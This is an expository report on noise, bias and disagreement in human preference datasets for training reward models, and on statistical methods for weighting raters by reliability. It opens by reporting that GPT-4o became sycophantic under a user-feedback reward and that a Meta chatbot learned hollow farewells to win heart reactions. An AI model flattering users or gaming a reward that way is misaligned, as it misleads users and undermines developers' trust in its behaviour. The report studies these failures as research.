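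OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a correction scores 0.3 higher than an agreeable wrong answer on the main signal and 0.5 lower on user feedback. With weights of 70% and 30%, the correction's combined score is 0.06 higher than the wrong answer's. With equal weights, it is 0.10 lower. If the base policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, optimisation at β = 10 lowers this to 12% with the 70/30 weights and raises it to 40% with equal weights.

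It is unclear how much the new signal contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the user feedback.

Meta published a more controlled test of a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight of this reward, and tested them on live users.

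| Weight of the emoji reward | Change in heart reactions | Effect on other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small drop in helpfulness, some loss of safety |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger drop in helpfulness, similar loss of safety |

Stronger optimisation also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which were optimised to attract hearts but did not make the answers more useful. The reward model had predicted real users' reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but those reactions captured only part of what makes an answer good.

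OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update was a separate mistake. The update generally did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because users had responded well.

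The testers' doubts came after training and did not affect the reward. If OpenAI had acted on them, it could have withheld the update, but the reward signals would have been just as biased. Correcting those signals would have required different feedback or different weights. The release began on 24 April, and by 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

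## What the errors in human feedback datasets look like

An outsider can estimate the informed share or the bias in a real dataset only if it has several labels on each comparison and records which rater gave each one. Few large public datasets have both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the dataset Community Alignment and compares it with HH-RLHF and PRISM. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger successor to HelpSteer2.

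| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Labels per comparison | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 crowdworkers | 169,352 | 1 | – |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people | 27,172 | 1 | – |
| MultiPref (2024) | Crowdworkers and domain experts | 10,461 | 4 | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Skilled annotators | About 12,000 | 3–5 | 0.39 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 people in five countries | 233,319 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | – |
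| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 people, including specialists | 40,476 | 3–5 | 0.89 after filtering |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version counts a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more heavily than one between two mild preferences.

PRISM, Community Alignment and MultiPref link labels to individual raters, and MultiPref also records how long each label took, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of preference strength. HH-RLHF does not link labels to raters, so outsiders cannot trace one person's habits through the data. Those habits could affect a noticeable part of the dataset, because its 115 raters supplied almost 1,500 labels each on average, while the median PRISM rater made 19 comparisons.

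HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one label per comparison, so they can't show how often raters agree. According to *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that crowdworkers agree only about 60–70% of the time.

The much higher kappa for HelpSteer3-Preference comes partly from a filter. For each comparison, Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most, and they dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart. In a choice between two answers, at least three of any five labels must match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if all five raters guessed. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale used here, but the kappa still overstates how well the raters agreed.

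The same filter can remove the labels of an informed minority. If two pharmacists strongly prefer the warfarin warning and three other raters mildly prefer the reassurance, the filter keeps the three mild labels and discards the pharmacists' labels.

### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Four very different crowds would all show 68% agreement between two raters, which is within the range that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

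| Crowd | Agreement | Labels for the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right 80% of the time | 68% | 80% |
| 60% of raters are always right, the others guess | 68% | 80% |
| 36% of comparisons are obvious, everyone guesses on the rest | 68% | 68% |
| Everyone is wrong 80% of the time | 68% | 20% |

With better data, a developer can tell some of these crowds apart. If the dataset identifies its raters, the developer can detect a group who are always right, because they always agree with each other. If each comparison has many labels, a mixture of obvious and impossible comparisons produces unanimous votes alongside even splits. But raters who are right 80% of the time and raters who are wrong 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement, however many labels they give. To tell them apart, the developer needs gold comparisons or some other knowledge of the right answers.

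A shared bias can also be too small to affect agreement much and still overturn an informed group. Two uninformed raters with the same bias b agree with probability

½ + 2b²

If two uninformed raters independently choose the wrong answer 55% of the time instead of 50%, their rate of agreement rises only from 50% to 50.5%. If only one rater in twenty is informed, the same bias among the others is enough to make the reward model prefer the wrong answer, even if the informed raters are always right.

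Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from unstable judgement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Differences in taste between people cannot explain these changes, so the raters' preferences contained a good deal of chance. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 79%. Participants were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than "slightly better" (59%), but this gap could also be due to chance.

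A high rate would not have shown that the participants were right, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every such test.

### How many labels are wrong

Without gold comparisons, researchers have estimated error rates by checking labels against model predictions. In HH-RLHF, these checks flag 7% to 39% of labels as possibly wrong, depending on the method.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one.

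| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (answers from online forums) | Humans | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 1.4% |

The estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are errors is doubtful. The analysis counts 321,600 samples, nearly twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the classifier classified each answer separately. It may then contradict a correct label when a good answer lost to a better one or a poor answer beat a worse one. If the quality of answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and raters always chose the better of two, a classifier that measured quality exactly and predicted that answers above 0.5 had won would still contradict 25% of the labels. Cleanlab flags only confident contradictions, so it would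 flag fewer than that, but it would still flag some labels even though the raters had made no mistakes.

The differences between datasets are also hard to interpret. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF contain scores for individual answers, which Pan and colleagues split into high and low at the median, so a classifier has an easier task on them than on HH-RLHF. A low share of flags means that labels are predictable, but predictable labels can still be wrong. For example, a rater who scored answers only by length would receive very few flags.

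Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each time with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the comparisons, the models on average gave the rejected answer a higher score, although they had been trained on the opposite label. In one of these, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater had chosen "That's a tough one" over a list of sensible strategies.

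They then had GPT-4 label a separate part of the dataset. Its labels matched the raters' on 96% of the comparisons where the reward models scored the raters' choice furthest above the alternative, 54% where the two scores were nearly equal, and 16% where the raters' choice scored furthest below. This is reasonable evidence that many of the labels the reward models contradict are wrong, provided that GPT-4 and the reward models don't share mistaken preferences.

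A model trained only on the 20% of labels with the least support did worse than chance on other comparisons. Random errors would also have this effect, so the result is not evidence that the raters' errors lean in one direction. A model trained only on mistakes learns the reverse of the right preference, even if the mistakes were originally scattered among a larger number of correct labels.

In an earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why labels were unreliable. They compared the raters' choices in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench. All eight models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in 7% of comparisons, and five to seven did in a further 19%. At least five models did so in 39% of comparisons about harmlessness and 21% of those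 about helpfulness.

Three people then relabelled 160 of these comparisons and explained their decisions. Unlike the original raters, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad. From their notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- plain mistakes by the original rater
- questions whose best answer depends on the user's tastes
- different criteria, such as whether to answer directly or first ask for details
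- different thresholds for calling an answer good or bad
- two answers that both give harmful advice
- two answers that are both wrong or irrelevant

Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label. If that held for the whole dataset, plain mistakes of this kind would make up at most 4.5% of its labels. Where the three people disagreed among themselves, plain mistakes accounted for 2% of cases, and nearly all the rest came from differences in taste, criteria or thresholds. These percentages come from a small sample, so they are better evidence of what kinds of problem exist than of how common each is.

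When both answers are bad, a rater who has to pick one may effectively choose at random. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend adding a "both are bad" option. They also reversed the labels where all eight reward models scored the rejected answer higher, and removed many comparisons between two bad answers. A model trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% of preferences, compared with 72% for one trained on the original data. But they tested each model on comparisons from its own version of the dataset, so part of the gain may come from cleaner test data.

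The eight models in the committee are also not fully independent. Developers typically train such models on the same few preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, so all eight may get a correctly labeled pair wrong for the same reason.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not reflect real preferences. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and looked for raters who gave different scores to similar prompts. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

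Of the 673 pairs of scores, 240 (36%) differed by at least 15 points and were counted as inconsistent. This overstates the problem, because the scores covered only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

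The less consistent raters were also more permissive. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen out these raters in advance.

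The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but the main text describes them as the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves supplied the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

Random guessing on a scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose careful raters give a typical harmful prompt a score of 76, and inattentive raters give it the same score half the time and otherwise pick a random number from 0 to 100. The inattentive raters will average 63, which is 13 points lower, even though they are no more permissive. If the same people instead chose the more harmful of two prompts, their guesses would cancel out. There is also a ceiling effect, since a rater who scores almost everything above 90 will rarely be inconsistent by 15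 points.

The study is therefore good evidence that unreliable raters can shift the average score and change majority verdicts, but weaker evidence that they would bias comparisons. It also has no gold labels, so the stricter raters may not have been more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters as a whole hardly favoured either position. Their average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second answer is much better). Even a strong bias towards the first answer would do little lasting damage if the developer placed the answers in random order, because this bias would favour the better answer as often as the worse one.

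Length is more likely to produce a harmful bias. Earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that raters as a group tend to favour longer answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that length was the most common cause of the disagreements they examined, contributing to 38% of those in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Raters can share a bias and still disagree often. If 60% of raters favour the longer answer when they cannot judge the content, their shared bias is 10 percentage points above an even split, but two raters chosen at random still disagree 48% of the time. A developer who saw only these frequent disagreements might well conclude that the errors were random.

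Raters who work for the same company can also develop shared habits. Two companies supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm preferences, while Translated's raters, who handled the languages other than English, more often gave mild ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be decisive, though they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers more alike. This habit affects only the strength of preferences, but a company's training could also affect their direction.

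### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref is well suited to measuring how lay raters differ from experts, because two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair of answers (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*). The published kappa of 0.27 pools all four raters, so it does not show whether the experts agree with each other more than the crowdworkers do.

Separate agreement rates for pairs of experts, pairs of crowdworkers, and mixed pairs would reveal much more about the kind of error. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time on questions about drugs, and errors are independent. Two experts then agree 82% of the time. If the crowdworkers guess, they agree with each other 50% of the time and with an expert 50% of the time. If a shared bias makes them wrong 70% of the time, they agree with each other 58% of the time, but with an expert only 34% of the time. Random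 error cannot explain why crowdworkers would agree with each other more often than chance and with experts less often than chance.

Developers would have to make this check topic by topic. If crowdworkers are as reliable as experts on half of the questions and biased on the other half, they agree with experts 58% of the time overall, and that average doesn't show that the bias is confined to certain questions. The experts may also share preferences, such as for technical detail.

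*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combines human and machine labels, acknowledges that its human annotators may not be experts in every type of mathematics and coding problem. It also reports prompts for which non-specialists could not easily tell which answer was better. On these comparisons, the informed share of ordinary raters may be close to zero, and collecting more labels from them would not help.

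Wang, Zeng and colleagues tried to raise the share of informed raters by recruiting specialists. They required a relevant degree for questions about science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering for questions about code. Raters could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. After filtering, the specialists' kappa was 0.89 for science and 0.90 for code, compared with 0.90 for general questions. These figures can't show whether the specialists were more accurate, because the filter raised agreement in every group and raters can agree on a wrong answer.

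### Labels from language models

A developer can avoid human inconsistency by having a language model choose between the answers. UltraFeedback, for example, used GPT-4 to score answers to about 64,000 prompts. A single model labels similar questions in much the same way, so it makes fewer random errors than a crowd of raters, but it repeats its mistakes. If the model is consistently wrong on one kind of comparison, the dataset contains no informed labels that could outweigh the wrong ones.

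According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 picks the right answer in 86% of RewardBench comparisons. It also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. A reward model trained on its labels can learn this preference.

Using several language models as raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, measured agreement on 300 randomly selected samples. Two humans agreed nearly 80% of the time, and two language models more than 90%. Agreement between a human and a model was close to 80% in some cases and reached 90% in others. *TaP* concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

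The figures fit that conclusion, but the models could also agree often because they share mistakes. If humans were right 89% of the time, models were right 95% of the time, and all of them erred independently, two humans would agree 80% of the time, two models 90%, and a human and a model 85%. But two models that were each right only 86% of the time could also agree 90% of the time if they shared most of their mistakes. Both would then be wrong on 9% of comparisons, instead of the 2% expected if their errors were independent. A developer who trusted the labels on which both models agreed would accept all of these shared mistakes.

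Shared mistakes can also affect the tests developers use to find them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 chose which answers count as correct for some of the harder chat questions in RewardBench. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels has an advantage on those questions, including any that GPT-4 got wrong.

Human checks can reduce the problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that a language model's choices matched human-verified labels more often when human judgements guided it, and more often still when it was also given relevant examples. But this guidance can correct only the errors that the humans recognise.

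### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were fully informed. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different answers on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements in which every preference was slight or a tie. They classified samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

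| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. This is convincing for the disagreements they sampled, but it does not show that most wrong labels are harmless differences of taste, because a bias that leads all four raters to the same wrong answer produces no disagreement to sample. Errors in an answer also contributed to up to a quarter of the disagreements, and in those cases some raters may have noticed a mistake that others missed.

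Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that a question can have several valid answers, and that choosing a single winner hides this. For example, when asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. Three participants judged the three answers to each prompt, and each could accept any number of them. On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer.

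That percentage is less informative than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence because they can show that people accepted different answers on coherent grounds. The study had 20 participants and used prompts chosen to be contentious, so it cannot show how common such cases are in ordinary preference data.

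When the data don't record why raters disagree, a reward model must still give each answer a single score. A Bradley–Terry fit with equally many labels on each pair ranks answers by their average share of wins (the Borda count). Suppose raters compare the answers "1957", "1963", and an explanation of both dates. Of these raters, 60% rank "1957" first, the explanation second, and "1963" third, while the other 40% rank the explanation first, "1963" second, and "1957" third. The answer "1957" beats each alternative by 60 to 40, but the reward model ranks the explanation first because it wins 70% of its comparisons overall, including all of those with "1963". If the dataset contained no comparisons with "1963", the model would rank "1957" first, even though the raters' preferences were the same.

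In this example, the Borda count favours the most useful answer, but it isn't guaranteed to, because a label records which answer a rater chose and not how much the choice mattered to her. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer a recipe with peanuts and the tenth has a peanut allergy. The reward model will learn to score the peanut recipe much higher, and the allergy will appear in the data only as one dissenting label in ten.

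The rater with the allergy is in a minority, but not an informed one like the pharmacist and the nurse. The pharmacist knows something about warfarin that applies to every user who takes it, and the other raters would probably change their choice if she explained it. The nine who like peanuts are right about what suits them, and hearing about the allergy would not change what they want to eat. Giving the pharmacist's labels more weight brings the reward model closer to the right answer for everyone, while doing the same for the allergic rater would only take peanuts away from people who can safely eat them, when the policy could ask about allergies first.

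## Weighting raters by how well they agree

A developer who wants to give the pharmacist's labels more weight has to decide how much more. If he knew how often each rater picks the better answer, he could calculate the weights using probability theory. Usually he has only the labels, so most methods estimate a rater's reliability from how well she agrees with the others.

### The best weights when reliabilities are known

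Suppose a rater picks the better answer with probability p, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. If she picks A, the odds that A is better are p to 1 − p. When raters err independently, the odds from their votes multiply, so the logarithms add up. Each vote should therefore have a weight of

log( p / (1 − p) )

and the answer with the larger total should win. No other rule is right more often, according to a theorem in Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

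| Reliability p | Weight |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

A rater who guesses at random gets zero weight. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote for A counts as evidence for B. A rater who is right 95% of the time counts 7.3 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. If the pharmacist and the nurse are each right 95% of the time and the other eight raters guess, the pharmacist's and nurse's votes for the answer with the warfarin warning make the odds 361 to 1 that it is the better answer, however the other eight vote.

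Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group of five where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the stronger members alone, because the three weaker members can outvote them. A weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two stronger members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree.

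A small change in one member's reliability can change the best voting rule. If three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third has more weight than the other two together, so the best rule is to follow her alone, which is right 70% of the time. If the first member improves from 55% to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 71.9% of the time. The other two members' weights stay the same, because each weight depends only on that member's own reliability.

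That property requires independent errors. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and each of the others is right 90% of the time, so a unanimous vote must be wrong. The best rule follows a two-to-one majority but reverses a unanimous vote, which no set of weights can do.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

If the developer knew the right answers, he could count each rater's mistakes, and if he knew the reliabilities, he could infer the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both together in 1979. In its simplest form, with one reliability per rater, it works as follows:

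1. Take the majority's choice on each comparison as a first guess at the better answer.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability as the fraction of her labels that match these guesses.
3. Use the log-odds weights to recalculate the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Estimate the reliabilities again, counting each label by its probability of being right, and return to step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

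Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation. Step 3 is the expectation step, and step 4 is the maximisation step, which sets the reliabilities to the values that make the recorded labels most probable.

For Shapley and Grofman's five voters, with unlimited comparisons, the estimates develop like this:

| Estimate | Two stronger raters | Three weaker raters |
|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 85.6% | 68.1% |
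| After one recalculation | 88.0% | 62.2% |
| After two | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| True reliability | 90% | 60% |

Weaker raters look better than they are when compared with the majority vote, partly because their own votes count toward it. As the stronger raters gain weight, the guesses about the correct labels improve, and so do the estimates of each rater's reliability.

Dawid and Skene's full model replaces each rater's single reliability with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each possible label for each possible true answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this model to preference data with three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. With the matrix, they can distinguish a rater who often calls a tie from one who often picks the worse answer. They average the probabilities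 of a correct label to get a reliability score, and discard comparisons whose most probable true label is a tie.

They then use the labels for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Comparisons get more weight when reliable raters agree on them, but the formula still gives a comparison that splits those raters evenly at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

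The Dawid–Skene model has no parameter for the difficulty of a comparison, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out. A careful rater who receives mostly hard cases will disagree with others more often, and the model can fit this only by lowering its estimate of her reliability. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' claim that their scores do not unfairly penalise raters who label many ambiguous comparisons. The GLAD model adds a difficulty parameter for each item, but describes each rater with a single ability parameter.

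The loop can also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Every solution also has a mirror image that fits the labels equally well, in which all the right answers become wrong and a rater who was 90% accurate becomes 10% accurate. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the version in which most raters are right.

### Reading reliability from pairs of raters

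Agreement between pairs of raters contains the same information in a form that is easier to see. If two raters are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they agree with probability

½ + ½ (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

A rater with reliability p has skill 2p − 1, which is 1 for a rater who is always right and 0 for one who guesses at random. For any two raters, twice their rate of agreement, minus one, equals the product of their skills. If raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of comparisons, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58%, the product is 0.64 for raters 1 and 2 and 0.16 for each of the other two pairs. Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of her skill. Her skill is therefore 0.8 and her reliability is 90%. The same calculation, which uses no known answers, gives a reliability of 90% for rater 2 and 60% for rater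 3.

Estimating raters' reliabilities from their agreement alone takes at least three raters, because two raters give only one rate of agreement, which is not enough to determine both reliabilities. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used only two language models to classify code comments, started the Dawid–Skene loop from 400 human labels.

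With many raters, a developer can put the products for all pairs of raters into a table with a row and a column for each rater. If labels count as +1 and −1 and the answers appear in random order, this table is the covariance matrix of the labels. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two raters' skills, so the matrix's leading eigenvector is approximately proportional to the raters' skills. The spectral method uses the entries of this eigenvector as weights.

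These weights are less extreme than the log-odds. A 90% rater counts four times as much as a 60% rater, compared with 5.4 times under the optimal rule. In the group of five, both sets of weights produce the same winner every time.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) applied the spectral method to reinforcement learning from preferences. Its raters were simulated users who compared clips of simulated robots, mostly with error rates between 15% and 40%. In tests on 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users, the spectral labels were more accurate than majority-vote labels in about 90% of cases, usually by up to four percentage points. They were also more accurate than the best single user in nearly all cases. The advantage over majority vote was larger when the users differed more in accuracy, as expected, since equally accurate raters should get equal weights, which amounts to a majority vote.

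The researchers then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15 users. For one crowd, the spectral method reduced the error rate by about four points. Robots trained on these spectral labels performed better than robots trained on majority labels in all three tasks, and in two tasks they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. For the other crowd, the two methods produced similar labels, and the robots' performance differed less.

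The simulated users made mistakes independently of one another on any given pair of clips, although all were more likely to err when the clips were nearly equal in quality. Most gave less weight to the beginning of a clip than to its end, to varying degrees, so they shared a bias towards clips that ended well. The study also assumed that most users had the right goal in mind.

Another experiment tested simulated users with different preferences. Eleven preferred robots that ran forward, and four preferred robots that jumped high. Early in training, the spectral weights clearly separated the two groups, and the four who preferred jumping had weights around zero or below. But the labels did not establish that running was the right goal. If the developer had wanted a robot that jumps, the four users with the lowest weights would have been the informed ones.

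### A reliability parameter in the reward model

The methods so far produce one corrected label per comparison, and the developer trains the reward model afterwards. He can instead estimate reliability while fitting the scores. Each rater s then has a parameter β, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater s prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the reliability parameter used to simulate raters, not the optimisation strength. The developer now estimates it from the data, and it may be negative.

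Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, derive an expectation–maximisation loop for this model. For each comparison, let d be the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the other. With the scores held fixed, the loop updates a rater's parameter to

β = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

where the sums run over all her comparisons. The number κ depends on the current estimate. It is ¼ when βd is zero and shrinks as βd grows in either direction.

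Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs whose scores differ by 1 and picks the higher-scoring answer in 65 of them. The update moves β from 1 to 0.65 and then to 0.62, where it stays. This is the log-odds of 65%, the weight from the optimal voting rule. A rater who splits 50 to 50 gets zero, and one who picks the higher-scoring answer 35 times gets −0.62. The loop then recalculates the scores with the new parameters and repeats.

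An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each rater a fixed probability q of reporting the choice that the scores imply, and otherwise reverses it. The two models describe different kinds of unreliable rater. At a score difference of 4.4, a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 90% of the time, because even a rater with poor judgement can usually get an obvious case right. A rater with q = 0.75 picks it only 74% of the time, and would never exceed 75% however large the difference. The fixed probability better describes someone who understands half the topics and guesses on the rest.

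Shejole and colleagues tested these models on labels from real crowdworkers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers compared photographs of two people and judged who looked older, making about 250,000 judgements in total. The people's actual ages determined the correct answers. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read.

| Method | Pairs of faces ordered correctly | Pairs of passages ordered correctly |
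|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| The new method | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the faces, estimating reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age difference. The gain on the passages was larger, at 1.5 to 2 points, but that dataset is small. The errors in these labels were real rather than simulated, and nobody knows whether they were independent. People probably misjudge age in some of the same ways, for example because of grey hair, and a reliability parameter cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

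The method's advantage was much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed their answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, while the models with a signed reliability parameter held up best. But the spammers never outnumbered the original workers, and none favoured a wrong face because of something visible in it.

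This kind of model handles deliberately reversed labels easily because they are consistent. Once the model has learned a negative sign for a rater who is always wrong, that rater is as informative as one who is always right. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, TriTrust-PBRL, on this fact. The method trains a neural reward model together with a signed parameter for each rater, so that reliable raters end up with positive values, random ones near zero and reversed ones below zero.

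All the raters were simulated, and their labels were drawn independently. Three reliable raters and one who reversed her preferences taught a simulated robot arm to sweep an object into a hole. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust-PBRL and almost never with a method that weighted all raters equally. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. When the fourth rater guessed instead, every method learned the task and the differences were smaller.

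Hosseini and colleagues also compared their method, TriTrust-PBRL, with a Dawid–Skene variant that uses the fixed probability q. They used a walking task with two reliable raters, two random raters and one reversed rater. The walking robot reached a score of about 950 with TriTrust-PBRL. With the variant, it levelled off at around 850 and dropped to about 700 near the end. Both methods can represent all three kinds of rater, so the difference probably comes from how stably they train.

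The mirror-image problem is more serious here, because a reward model with the wrong sign trains the policy to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores equal and all raters equally trusted, so the first step is an ordinary fit to everyone's labels. With three reliable raters and one reversed rater, this start led to the right sign in all 200 runs, while large random starting scores did so in only 36% of runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the equal start led to the wrong sign every time.

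They then tried every mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed raters. The method found the right sign in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal, and failed when reversed raters were in the majority. Random raters had much less effect, though many of them could make the result less clear when the other two groups were close in size. A small informed group can therefore decide the result when the other raters are random, as in a simple vote, but this method also learns to ignore the random raters.

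### Language models and real disagreement

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply the same idea to the training of language models, using the fixed-probability version. For each label, they calculate the probability w that it is correct, from the rater's estimated reliability q and the model's own probability m for the answer the rater chose:

w = mq / (mq + (1 − m)(1 − q))

They train the policy towards w instead of towards certainty, and update each rater's reliability to the average w of her labels.

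Because the model's own prediction enters the formula, a rater who contradicts the model loses influence. Suppose the model gives the warfarin warning a probability of 0.1, and the pharmacist chooses it. Ordinary training pushes the prediction up in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If her estimated reliability is 90%, w is 0.5 and the push falls to 0.4. If earlier disagreements have reduced her reliability to 60%, w is 0.14 and the push is 0.04, about a twentieth of its ordinary size. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause their method to give too much weight to the wrong labels.

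They tested it mostly on data that did not identify raters, so they treated all the labels as if they came from one person. The method could then use only the model's own predictions to tell good labels from bad ones. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length. Adding the method to four training algorithms improved the adjusted win rate in all eight combinations of algorithm and model, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, came with the initial reliability set to 90%. With settings of 55%, 75% or 99%, the win rate reached only about 31%.

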